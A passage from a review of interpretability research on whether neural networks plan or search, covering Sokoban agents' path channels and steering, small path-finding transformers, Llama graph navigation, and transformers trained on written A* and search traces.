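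In individual levels, the arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once. In one level, they first pointed a box into a corridor it would have blocked, then changed to a longer route. In others, the paths for two boxes led to the same target before one path changed to lead elsewhere. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent evaluating its plans. The levels were handmade and the examples hand-picked, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often.

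The same process worked on boards unlike those in training. The agent had trained with four boxes, but the arrows also connected boxes to targets on boards with five or six. They did so even when the agent was missing from the board, although some of these plans later vanished.

The experimenters also changed walls during play. In five examples, they added a wall that blocked the planned route, and the arrows shifted to another route each time. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the arrows changed in only three. An agent that searched from scratch before every move should have found all five shortcuts. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

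### Steering the plan

To test whether the arrows control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option. They then added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route, and the appropriate direction vector to the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

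| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success rates varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent, so the evidence is the difference in success rate between the two kinds of vector. That difference is large for the agent's path in every layer and for the box's route in layer 3, but much smaller for the box's route in layer 1.

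Much of the effect came from ruling out the short route by marking it "never". Without those marks, steering worked less well, especially for the agent's own path. But the experimenters marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent completed the rest.

The experimenters also used steering to help the agent. In 200 levels similar to the corridor test, it solved none without thinking time. They then added an arrow at the corridor entrance, as if the agent already planned to walk in. When they did this in layer 2, the agent usually pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level. Since the arrow could replace the missing thinking time, this is good evidence that thinking time helps by extending the plan.

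Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found limits to this control. Their agent would not follow an arrow that pushed a box somewhere it would obviously get stuck. On a nearly empty board, they steered a box along a winding route for four steps, but when they stopped, the agent switched to a simpler route. They considered the evidence for a plan conclusive but found "very little evidence in favor of *search*", because they could not find two plans held at once or anything that recorded how good a plan was.

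### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for those missing parts in the weights of a Sokoban agent. This agent has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied, but was trained separately and for longer.

Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, the researchers classified 59 as *path channels*, which store future moves. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. The arrows are therefore visible in the activations without a probe.

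The following is a simplified example of the process. B is a box, T is the target and X is a wall. We assume the agent can always get behind the box to push it.

```
B . . X
. X X X
. . . T
```

The box can move right to a dead end, or down and then right to the target. Below, > marks a high value in the "right" channel, v marks one in the "down" channel, and * marks high values in both.

One set of kernels starts the paths by responding to the objects on the board. It activates the possible directions at the box and "right" on the square from which a push would put a box on the target.

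```
* . . X
. X X X
. . > T
```

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen each path one square at a time. They work forward from the box along the top row and down the left side, and backward from the target along the bottom row. After two rounds, the paths meet in the lower left corner.

```
* > > X
v X X X
> > > T
```

For the "right" channel along one row, we can write a simplified update as

r′(x) = r(x) + f · r(x − 1) + b · r(x + 1),

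where r(x) is the value at column x, and f and b are positive weights. The f term extends a path forward, to the right, and the b term extends it backward. Other kernels join one direction to another so that a path can turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

**Pruning the dead end.** When the top path reaches the wall, the network produces a negative value there. In the formula, r(x + 1) is now negative, so the b term lowers the value on the square before the wall. The next update lowers the value on the square before that, and so on back to the box. The minus sign marks where this has begun:

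```
* > - X
v X X X
> > > T
```

The same kernels extend a promising path when the value they pass along is positive and erase a failed one when it is negative.

**Choosing between directions.** At the box, the "right" and "down" channels suppress each other. The dead end has weakened "right", so "down" wins:

```
v . . X
v X X X
> > > T
```

The plan is now to push the box down twice and right three times. Other channels copy this route to the squares where the agent has to stand, and a final group of channels selects the next move.

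In the real network, these stages overlap and each direction has several channels. Some channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others store later moves. The network can therefore store both a rightward push for one box and a downward push for another box that will cross the same square later. The two plans don't cancel each other because only the short-term channels compete.

### Testing the mechanism

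Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step. The channels could still compute new values from the current board, but they lost any plan they had stored. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers did the same to random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. Long-term plans therefore seem to be stored mainly in the path channels.

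Changing the values in these channels also controlled the agent's next action better than probes did. For channels that store box moves, the success rate was 86.3%, versus 82.5% for a probe. For channels that store the agent's own moves, it was 53.2%, versus 20.7%. The researchers think the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

To test pruning, the researchers used a 20×20 level in which a path growing back from the target runs into a wall. Normally the path weakens and another branch replaces it. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in cases, taken from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where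 negative values also serve other purposes. In a separate test on a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels through which "right" and "down" compete left both routes active.

The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, before the paths could meet. This suggested that stronger kernels would carry a path further. The agent had failed the level with the dead end at sizes of 30×30 and above, but it solved a 40×40 version when the researchers multiplied the kernels that update its memory by 1.2. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, that value left the plan stuck in a loop.

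The original output layer works only on 10×10 boards, so the researchers used a small probe to read the agent's moves from its activations. The memory and planning weights needed no further training. This result strongly supports the explanation, because the researchers used that explanation to predict which weights to change. The repair is limited to a few types of level, and the paths faded again on still larger boards. In the 2024 study, the agent solved 59 of 480 levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions even without stronger kernels, including one that took 128 thinking steps.

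### Whether this is search

When a box has two possible routes, the agent appears to do everything that runtime search requires. Both routes are active in the path channels at once. The extension kernels encode where each push would take the box, so they are part of a transition model. Walls lower the value of routes that cannot work, and competition between directions then determines which way the box goes. For box routes, this comes much closer to demonstrating search than anything found in Leela.

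How the network values a route is less clear. Each step lowers the score, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the values in the path channels don't fall with length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by setting the agent's memory to contain two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each complete except for its last two squares. The agent chose the longer route because the activation along its straight path was stronger when it arrived. When they left three squares unfinished on the long route and two on the short one, the agent chose the short one.

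In normal play, a short route usually wins because it connects first. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths in much the same way, by expanding every path at the same pace and stopping when one reaches the goal. The agent's method can therefore count as search even though it never calculates a route's length. But it compares routes by how soon and how strongly they connect, which is a cruder test than comparing the rewards they would earn. Biases in the weights also affect the choice. In one level with two equally good routes, the network chose "down" over "right" because its "down" channels reinforce themselves more.

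The hardest decisions in Sokoban involve several boxes at once, because moving one can block another. Bush and colleagues saw plans change when two boxes were heading for the same target, but nobody has traced that process in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear interpretation. The agent may therefore search for routes but use heuristics to decide which box to move and when.

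Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that searches for ways to score well on an internal objective. The path channels favour some routes over others, but it is less certain that they represent an objective separate from those routes, and the experiments changed the agent's plans but not its goal.

### Other networks and other games

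The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more agents of the same design and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the same competition between directions.

Bush and colleagues also examined a network with a single layer that ran nine times before each move, and another with nine layers that ran once. Probes found the same arrows in both, and steering worked. Five thinking steps helped the nine-layer agent solve an extra 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, but the single-layer agent gained only 0.8%.

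Another network was a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's moves until about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned the box routes and then the agent's path. Steering also worked on this network. A network without memory can't benefit from standing still, because it repeats the same computation at every step. The lack of a gain from thinking time is therefore not evidence that a network doesn't plan.

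All these networks process a grid with convolutional kernels, and each push in Sokoban moves a box one square on a grid, so they can naturally store a plan as arrows and extend it one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that is another grid game. A chess network might need a different method because some pieces can cross the board in one move, and a language model has no board on which to lay out its plan.

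Evidence from less orderly games is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that had to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96×96 world while seeing only the area around it. The agent first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where it had found food. It preferred places where it had seen more cows and met fewer predators. A linear probe on its activations could predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

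The probe succeeded only on agents that were also trained to report their current position. On agents without that training, the probe did no better than chance, and those agents also performed worse in large worlds. An agent that stored a value for each place could show the same preferences without comparing possible trips, and a habit of following certain routes could make its future position predictable. Editing the destination in the agent's activations and blocking the direct path to it would be a better test.

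## Reading the algorithm out of small path-finding transformers

The Sokoban agent was unusually easy to study because its activations match the layout of the board. A transformer that receives a graph as a shuffled list of edges has no such layout. Researchers can compensate by training a small transformer from scratch on path-finding alone. They know which algorithms solve the task, so they can work out what patterns each would produce in the activations. They also control the training data, so they can add or remove shortcuts. Because a program generates the graphs, they can check a proposed mechanism on thousands of new ones, sorted by path length.

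### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The input lists the edges, then a goal at the end of some branch, then the root. The network writes the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised them, because a single tree shape can be labelled in up to 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, ways.

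Here is a smaller tree with its root on the left:

```
9 --- 1 --- 4 --- 6 --- 11
|                 |
7 --- 3           2
```

The goal is 11, and the network has to choose between 1 and 7. The first layer does two jobs. For every edge, it copies the parent to the child's position in the list, so the position of 11 in the edge (6,11) now holds both nodes. It also copies the goal to the final token, where the network computes its answer. Each later layer finds the edge that leads into the node copied last, and copies that edge's parent:

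| Layer | Edge found | Node added at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 11 |
| 2 | (6,11) | 6 |
| 3 | (4,6) | 4 |
| 4 | (1,4) | 1 |
| 5 | (9,1) | 9 |

The chain has reached the current position, 9, so the right first step is to node 1, which the chain reached just before 9. Brinkmann and colleagues call this method *backward chaining*. Every node has only one parent, as on a star graph, so the climb never involves a choice. It therefore counts as look-ahead but not runtime search.

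Probes confirmed both functions of the first layer. A probe for the whole edge at the child's position had an F1 score of 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. The score of a probe for the goal at the final token rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

To test the climb itself, the researchers used *causal scrubbing*, a form of patching that swaps activations only between inputs for which the hypothesis predicts the same content. In the example, layer 3 should add node 4, which is two edges above the goal. The researchers would take a different tree that also has node 4 two edges above its goal, and copy the output of layer 3's head from one run to the other. If the head does only what the hypothesis claims, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

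This is stronger evidence than an ordinary patch that breaks the answer, because it tests what the head contributes, not just whether the head matters. The main limitation is that the analysis covered only edge lists ordered from the ends of the branches back to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. Preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

### When the path is longer than the layers allow

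With six layers, the network can climb at most five edges. In one tree that Brinkmann and colleagues examined, the root has two long branches:

- 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11
- 9, 7, 8, 14, 4, 3, 2

The goal is node 11, which is nine edges from the root, and climbing five steps from it reaches only node 15. The network handles such cases by running several climbs at once. It uses positions whose contents it doesn't need, such as commas, as working memory. At each of these *register tokens*, the network stores a node and climbs from it before reading the goal.

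By the end of layer 4, each climb covers three edges. Suppose one register token started from node 6 and another from node 13:

| Position | Nodes stored after layer 4 |
|---|---|
| Final token | 11, 10, 12, 6 |
| First register token | 6, 0, 15, 13 |
| Second register token | 13, 5, 1, 9 |

The last two layers can join these pieces where they overlap, which links 11 to 9 and gives 1 as the first step. To test whether the network relies on such pieces, the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones, as the explanation predicts.

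The network also has a fallback heuristic. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children and lower those of nodes at the end of a branch. This avoids immediate dead ends and works best on long paths, which leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches. It can't help in the tree above, because neither 1 nor 7 is a dead end. The network therefore uses look-ahead on short paths and combines it with the heuristic on long ones. Its overall accuracy of 99.7% doesn't distinguish between these cases.

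The limit applies to a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses shallow transformers that solve the same kind of task by writing out the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In most graphs, a node can have several parents, so a search backward from the goal may also branch. The shortcut-resistant training graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* include extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. Without these nodes, no node would have more than one parent, and backward chaining would always work. A six-layer network learned these graphs almost perfectly.

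According to Saparov and colleagues, this network stores a set of reachable nodes at each node's token. In every layer, a token finds another token whose node is already in its set, and adds that token's set to its own. On a chain that runs from node 1 to node 9, the set at node 1 could grow like this:

| Merge | Set at node 1 before | Set it adds | Farthest node reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 2, 3 (from node 2) | 3 |
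| Second | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 (from node 3) | 5 |
| Third | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 (from node 5) | 9 |

Each merge doubles the reach, as in the link-doubling method described earlier, whereas backward chaining from a single position adds only one edge per layer. Once the sets are large enough, any neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal is a correct first step.

To check this, the researchers changed the strength of the network's attention links one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer, directly or through a later layer. They then altered the node labels and positions in the input to find out what information each important link depended on, and joined the links into a map of the computation for that input. They counted an input as explained if information about every node on the correct path reached the output through an unbroken series of merges. They analysed 2,000 inputs,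 100 for each look-ahead depth. Merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks, but the method did not find merging in a network with random weights.

The random network is an important control because a procedure that assembles links into a path might find one in any network. But the criterion covers only the correct path. The network is searching if it also builds sets for the wrong neighbours and checks which set contains the goal, but it is only looking ahead if the wrong neighbours' sets don't affect the answer. A tester could settle this by editing a wrong neighbour's set so that it appears to contain the goal. A network that compares the sets should then often switch to that neighbour.

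The maps also show that many merges did not use the largest sets available, so the reach grew more slowly than it could have. This may be why the network trained on depths up to 12 failed beyond depth 14.

### Why training fails on larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. The share that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training was needed to get past it. Letting the networks write out their steps made the task easier, but they still had trouble with larger graphs.

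If the reach doubles with each layer, eight layers are more than enough for graphs of this size, so the networks failed to learn a method that they had enough layers to carry out. The experiments are weaker evidence about large language models, because even the larger networks were small by current standards. Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger networks, or training that moves from easy graphs to hard ones, might succeed.

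A later study, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, shows how training data can lead a network to the wrong method. The task is to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. Each layer of a simplified transformer can triple the distance over which it detects connections. If every node holds a set of the nodes within distance r, two nodes up to 2r apart have overlapping sets. One can then add the other's set, which extends its reach to 3r. With L layers, the transformer can detect connections over at most 3ᴸ edges, or nine edges for two layers.

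The researchers trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they got almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains entirely right, although no path in those graphs is longer than nine edges. The researchers' analysis suggests that the networks used a heuristic that treats two nodes as connected if both have many edges. Training on graphs with distances beyond nine had encouraged this heuristic, because merging can't connect such distant pairs within two layers, but the heuristic often guesses them correctly. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, the same kind of network learned a method that also worked on the two chains.

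Removing too much also hurts performance. In a one-layer version of the experiment, the network did best when the training graphs included distances right up to its limit but none beyond. So if a network relies on a heuristic, the tester should check whether its training data contained many problems that were too deep for it. The fallback heuristic in Brinkmann and colleagues' network fits this account, since the training trees included paths that the network couldn't climb in six layers. The account doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs, because those networks had enough layers.

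### The shortcut that star graphs teach

Path-finding networks can also learn a shortcut from their training. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph networks, for example, did no better than chance at choosing the first node, but copied each later node from the edge list. To detect the copying, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node and recorded what the network wrote next.

In the star graph shown earlier, the goal is 77 and the right first step is 31. If the tester instead supplies 42, which is on the wrong arm, a network that uses the shortcut continues along that arm with 8, 63 and 5. In most of the experiments, networks followed the supplied arm nearly 100% of the time. This result alone doesn't show that a network failed to plan, because no route leads from 42 to 77, so even a network that had planned correctly might follow the arm. Together with chance accuracy on the first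 node, it shows that the network can follow edges but doesn't use the goal to choose its first step.

According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, the network fails because once it can copy every later node, only the first node provides any training signal for tracing the whole arm. If tracing takes four operations and the network has ten candidates for each, there are 10⁴ combinations, and nearly all perform no better than guessing.

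Removing the shortcut is not enough to solve this problem. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, networks still failed when they had to output only the first node, which leaves nothing to copy. Those graphs required a look-ahead of four, the depth at which the small transformer tested by Xu and colleagues also failed. The shortcut is harmful because it lets the network predict the later nodes by copying, when learning to predict them without it could have taught the network parts of the trace.

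Small changes to the training can restore that signal. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept ordinary next-token training but hid or replaced some of the correct nodes in the network's input. To predict a node whose predecessors are hidden, the network has to trace part of the arm, an easier version of the full task. Networks then learned some star graphs, though they succeeded less often as the arms became longer or more numerous. This refutes the broad claim that next-token training can't teach look-ahead.

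Another remedy is to train the network to predict more than one token ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on star graphs with two arms of five nodes in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. Networks trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while networks trained the ordinary way stayed at 50%. In a two-layer network trained on shorter arms, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the edge leading into it. The researchers saw the same pattern in an eight-layer network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on every star graph tested for networks trained to predict their own next activations as well as the next token.

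Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every step, where copying an edge can't reveal the next node. Here, ordinary training did improve with more data and larger networks, but training to predict several tokens still worked better in most settings. These trees are also a better test for the shortcut, because a network has to use the goal at every step.

### No textbook algorithm in Llama

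Reading an algorithm out of a language model trained on general text is much harder. In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, a graph navigation task and looked for two standard algorithms. *Breadth-first search* visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. *Depth-first search* follows one route to its end before backing up to try another.

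The researchers extracted possible sequences of visited nodes from the activations, layer by layer, and neither algorithm matched them. The model's attention shifted gradually toward the correct path as it processed the prompt, and its representation of the goal moved away from that of a competing node. They concluded that the model does not seem to search step by step or use an accurate map, and that it relies more on what they call "policy-dependent shifts".

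This negative result is evidence against two particular orders of visiting nodes, but not against look-ahead or search in general. The small networks use backward chaining, which starts at the goal, or merging, which extends the sets of all nodes at once. Neither visits nodes in the order of a textbook search from the start, so the same comparison could come out negative for a network that looks ahead almost perfectly.

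The positive findings don't identify a method either. Attention could shift toward the correct path whether the network uses backward chaining, merging or a good heuristic, and any network that answers correctly has to separate the goal from its competitors at some point. *Position*, a companion paper by Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), mentions other possible methods, including *amortised inference*, in which a network compresses frequently used inferences into a direct mapping from problem to answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* also notes that large trained models appear to search only approximately, guided by heuristics, which would make an exact match with any algorithm unlikely.

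A more informative study would add backward chaining and merging to the list of candidate algorithms, and first test its methods on a small network whose algorithm is known. It would then intervene in Llama on problems the model solves. If Llama chains backward, for example, some layer should represent the node two edges above the goal. Replacing that node with one from another branch should make the model choose the first step toward that branch. If the intervention worked in the small network but failed at every layer and token in Llama, that would be evidence against backward chaining in Llama.

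## Testing models trained on written search traces

Researchers can train a transformer to write out its search before it answers, so that its number of layers no longer limits how many steps the search can take. This *search trace* lists the options the model explores and the ones it abandons, so a tester can read it without probes. But a model may write a convincing trace and still get its answer some other way.

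### A search on four squares

A* keeps a *frontier*, the set of squares it has found but not yet examined. For each square, it records the cost so far (the number of steps from the start) and an estimated cost to go (here, the distance to the goal if there were no walls). The next square it examines is always the one in the frontier with the lowest sum of these two costs.

In this maze, a wall separates the lower right square from the goal:

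```
+-------+-------+
|  0 1     1 1  |
|         goal  |
+       +-------+
|  0 0     1 0  |
| start         |
+-------+-------+
```

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) turned each operation of A\* into a line of text. "Create" adds a square to the frontier, and "close" removes it for examination. Each line ends with the cost so far and the estimated cost to go.

| Trace | Frontier afterwards | What happens |
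|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | 0 0 | The search begins at the start |
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | empty | A* examines the start |
| create 1 0 c1 c1 | 1 0 | It finds the square to the right |
| create 0 1 c1 c1 | 1 0 and 0 1 | It finds the square above |
| close 1 0 c1 c1 | 0 1 | The sums are tied, and A* happens to pick the dead end |
| close 0 1 c1 c1 | empty | A* turns to the other square |
| create 1 1 c2 c0 | 1 1 | It finds the goal |
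| close 1 1 c2 c0 | empty | The search ends |

The plan follows the trace: 0 0, 0 1, 1 1.

The researchers made training data by running an A* program on many mazes and storing each maze with its trace and plan. The model learned to predict the trace and then the plan, one token at a time. In the test, it receives only the maze and writes the trace and plan without the A* program. Each new line requires only a small computation, such as finding the frontier entry with the lowest sum, because the earlier lines store the intermediate results. If the plan depends on the steps in the trace, the model is doing runtime search.

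### The first models, in 2024

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers with 15 to 175 million parameters from scratch. In one experiment, A* broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had exactly one correct trace. On more than 90% of new mazes, the models wrote traces thousands of tokens long without error. Models trained on plans alone did much worse when they had 100,000 training mazes or fewer, and their performance dropped quickly as the mazes grew.

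The advantage was smaller on 200 new Sokoban puzzles:

| Parameters | Training text | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Plans alone | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | Traces and plans | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 45 million | Shortened traces and plans | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | Plans alone | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | Traces and plans | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Plans alone | 96.5% | 92.2% |

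The largest model didn't write out a search, yet it solved slightly more puzzles than any other model, so a high score on these puzzles is not evidence that a written trace was necessary.

The third row is Searchformer, from Lehnert and colleagues. They had the 45-million-parameter model write 32 traces for each training puzzle. They then took the shortest trace that ended in an optimal plan and, if it was shorter than the original, replaced the original with it in the training data. After three rounds, the model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than the A* program's.

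Apart from differences in how ties are broken, no algorithm that uses the same estimates can examine fewer states than A* and still guarantee the shortest solution. If the model examines fewer, it may have learned better estimates or which ties to favour, or it may skip states that A* has to rule out. In each case it no longer imitates the original program, and a line-by-line comparison would wrongly count its improvements as errors.

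In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on searches that included mistakes. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and must use each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 10 and 3, and these give only 13 or 7. It goes back and multiplies 2 by 3, which leads to 11 or 1. It goes back again, adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and adds the other 5 to reach 10.

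Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 written search traces with 12 search strategies, and only 57% of the traces reached the target. A model with 250 million parameters trained on these traces solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the same design trained only on correct solutions. Part of the gain comes from having more attempts, because a trace counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in it, while the other model wrote a single solution. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models trained on traces also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved.

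Mazes are better than Countdown for testing whether the written search affects the answer, because the model writes a maze plan separately from the trace and could ignore the trace. In Countdown, the answer is the last branch of the trace, so the two can't be independent.

### Training language models to search

Researchers have also trained existing language models on search traces. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters a list of facts and rules and had them write a proof of a given statement. A proof with any wrong step scored zero. Before training, the models proved almost nothing. After training, the best 3-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on the ProofWriter dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only worked examples in its prompt, scored 79.6%.

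The quality of A*'s estimates affected what the models could learn. With the exact remaining distance, A* takes few wrong turns, so its trace contains little more than the answer. Training on such traces worked well on ProofWriter but gave poor accuracy on a second dataset with many more possible steps. There, the most accurate models had learned from a search that used no estimates and explored widely. A short trace can mean that the model does more of the computation internally, because it has to find the right turn in its activations. The star-graph networks had great difficulty learning to do that, which would explain the poor accuracy on the second dataset.

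A model can't do this work internally if it can't see the problem. In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the model explores a hidden tree. At each node it visits, it is shown the node's children and a noisy estimate of the node's value, then chooses where to go next. One test used binary trees of depth six, with 126 nodes below the root and eight rewarded endpoints. The language model Qwen3-8B did no better than a program that picked unvisited nodes at random, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. Fine-tuning on search records improved it significantly. Small transformers trained from scratch learned to imitate several search strategies and could extend them, to some extent, to deeper trees.

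### What the learnability proofs cover

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn depth-first search on hidden trees when its only reward is for reaching the goal. One of the transformer's two attention heads tracks which children of the current node the model has already tried, and the other detects a failed branch and triggers a step back. The model first trains on trees of depth one, where it learns to leave a failed endpoint and avoid repeating itself. On trees of depth two, it learns to back out of a node whose children have all failed. These skills are enough to search deeper trees.

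The November 2026 paper *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* covers graphs that the model can see in full. A two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search if it writes down every node it visits. With more layers, it can also check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a certain distance. For k layers, where k is at least three, the look-ahead is

L = 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps,

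which gives two steps for three layers, nine for six and 129 for ten. Each added layer doubles the distance that the model can check from a neighbouring node. Such a model would combine written search with look-ahead in its activations, and would write fewer dead ends near the goal.

The doubling result shows only that suitable weights exist, and it assumes tokens can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't allow. The proof about learning covers only two layers, with the first fixed in advance, and uses relabelled copies of one carefully chosen graph as training data.

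Some searches are also harder to learn than others. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports that a small transformer took substantially longer to learn depth-first traces than breadth-first ones on trees of 20 nodes. To decide whether to step back in a depth-first search, the model has to check whether it has visited all of a node's children, and the record of those visits is scattered across the trace. A tester of such a model should therefore score the backtracking steps separately.

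### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Models trained on traces often do better than models trained on answers, but Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Semantics* that this doesn't prove the written search causes the improvement. They trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. In one version of the data, they paired each maze and its correct plan with the A* trace of a different maze.

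| Training text | Correct plans | Valid traces among them | Correct plans after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans alone | 10.0% | no traces | not reported |
| Matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% |

The difference between 79.9% and 83.3% is small for 1,000 test mazes and one training run each, but the difference between either figure and 10% is far too large to be chance. The mismatched traces therefore helped a great deal, even though they contained nothing about the maze the model had to solve. A model trained this way learns to write a trace unrelated to its maze, so it must find the route in its activations, either by a hidden search or by heuristics.

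Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The models may also have learned from the traces which squares are adjacent, or the extra tokens may have allowed more parallel computation. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

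Even the models trained on matching traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct plan. One model was trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Training that rewards answers can therefore make a model's traces less likely to follow the algorithm that generated its training traces.

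### Why the content can still matter

If a model succeeds with irrelevant traces, this shows only that this particular model doesn't need relevant ones. A model trained on matching traces may still depend on them, and some of the maze results suggest this. On cave-like mazes unlike the training data, the model trained on matching traces solved none, while the model trained on swapped traces solved 11.7%. We would expect this if the first model relied on its traces and they were wrong on these mazes.

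The best evidence that the content of traces matters comes from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). Kambhampati is also an author, so the paper is as much a follow-up as a reply. The task was to solve synthetic school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

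| Operations needed | Matching traces | About 10% shuffled | About 30% shuffled | Traces from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15, on average | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.4% |

The model with swapped traces could solve nearly every problem of up to four operations without useful written steps, but at 15 operations it did barely better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. Its average was still 81.7% because most of the test problems were short. On long problems, the model needed written steps that were related to the question.

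Light damage to the traces did no harm, even though none of the resulting traces passed the checks. A trace can evidently carry useful intermediate results without being a valid derivation. Even for the model trained on matching traces, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every format and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a person skimming the text could easily miss the error.

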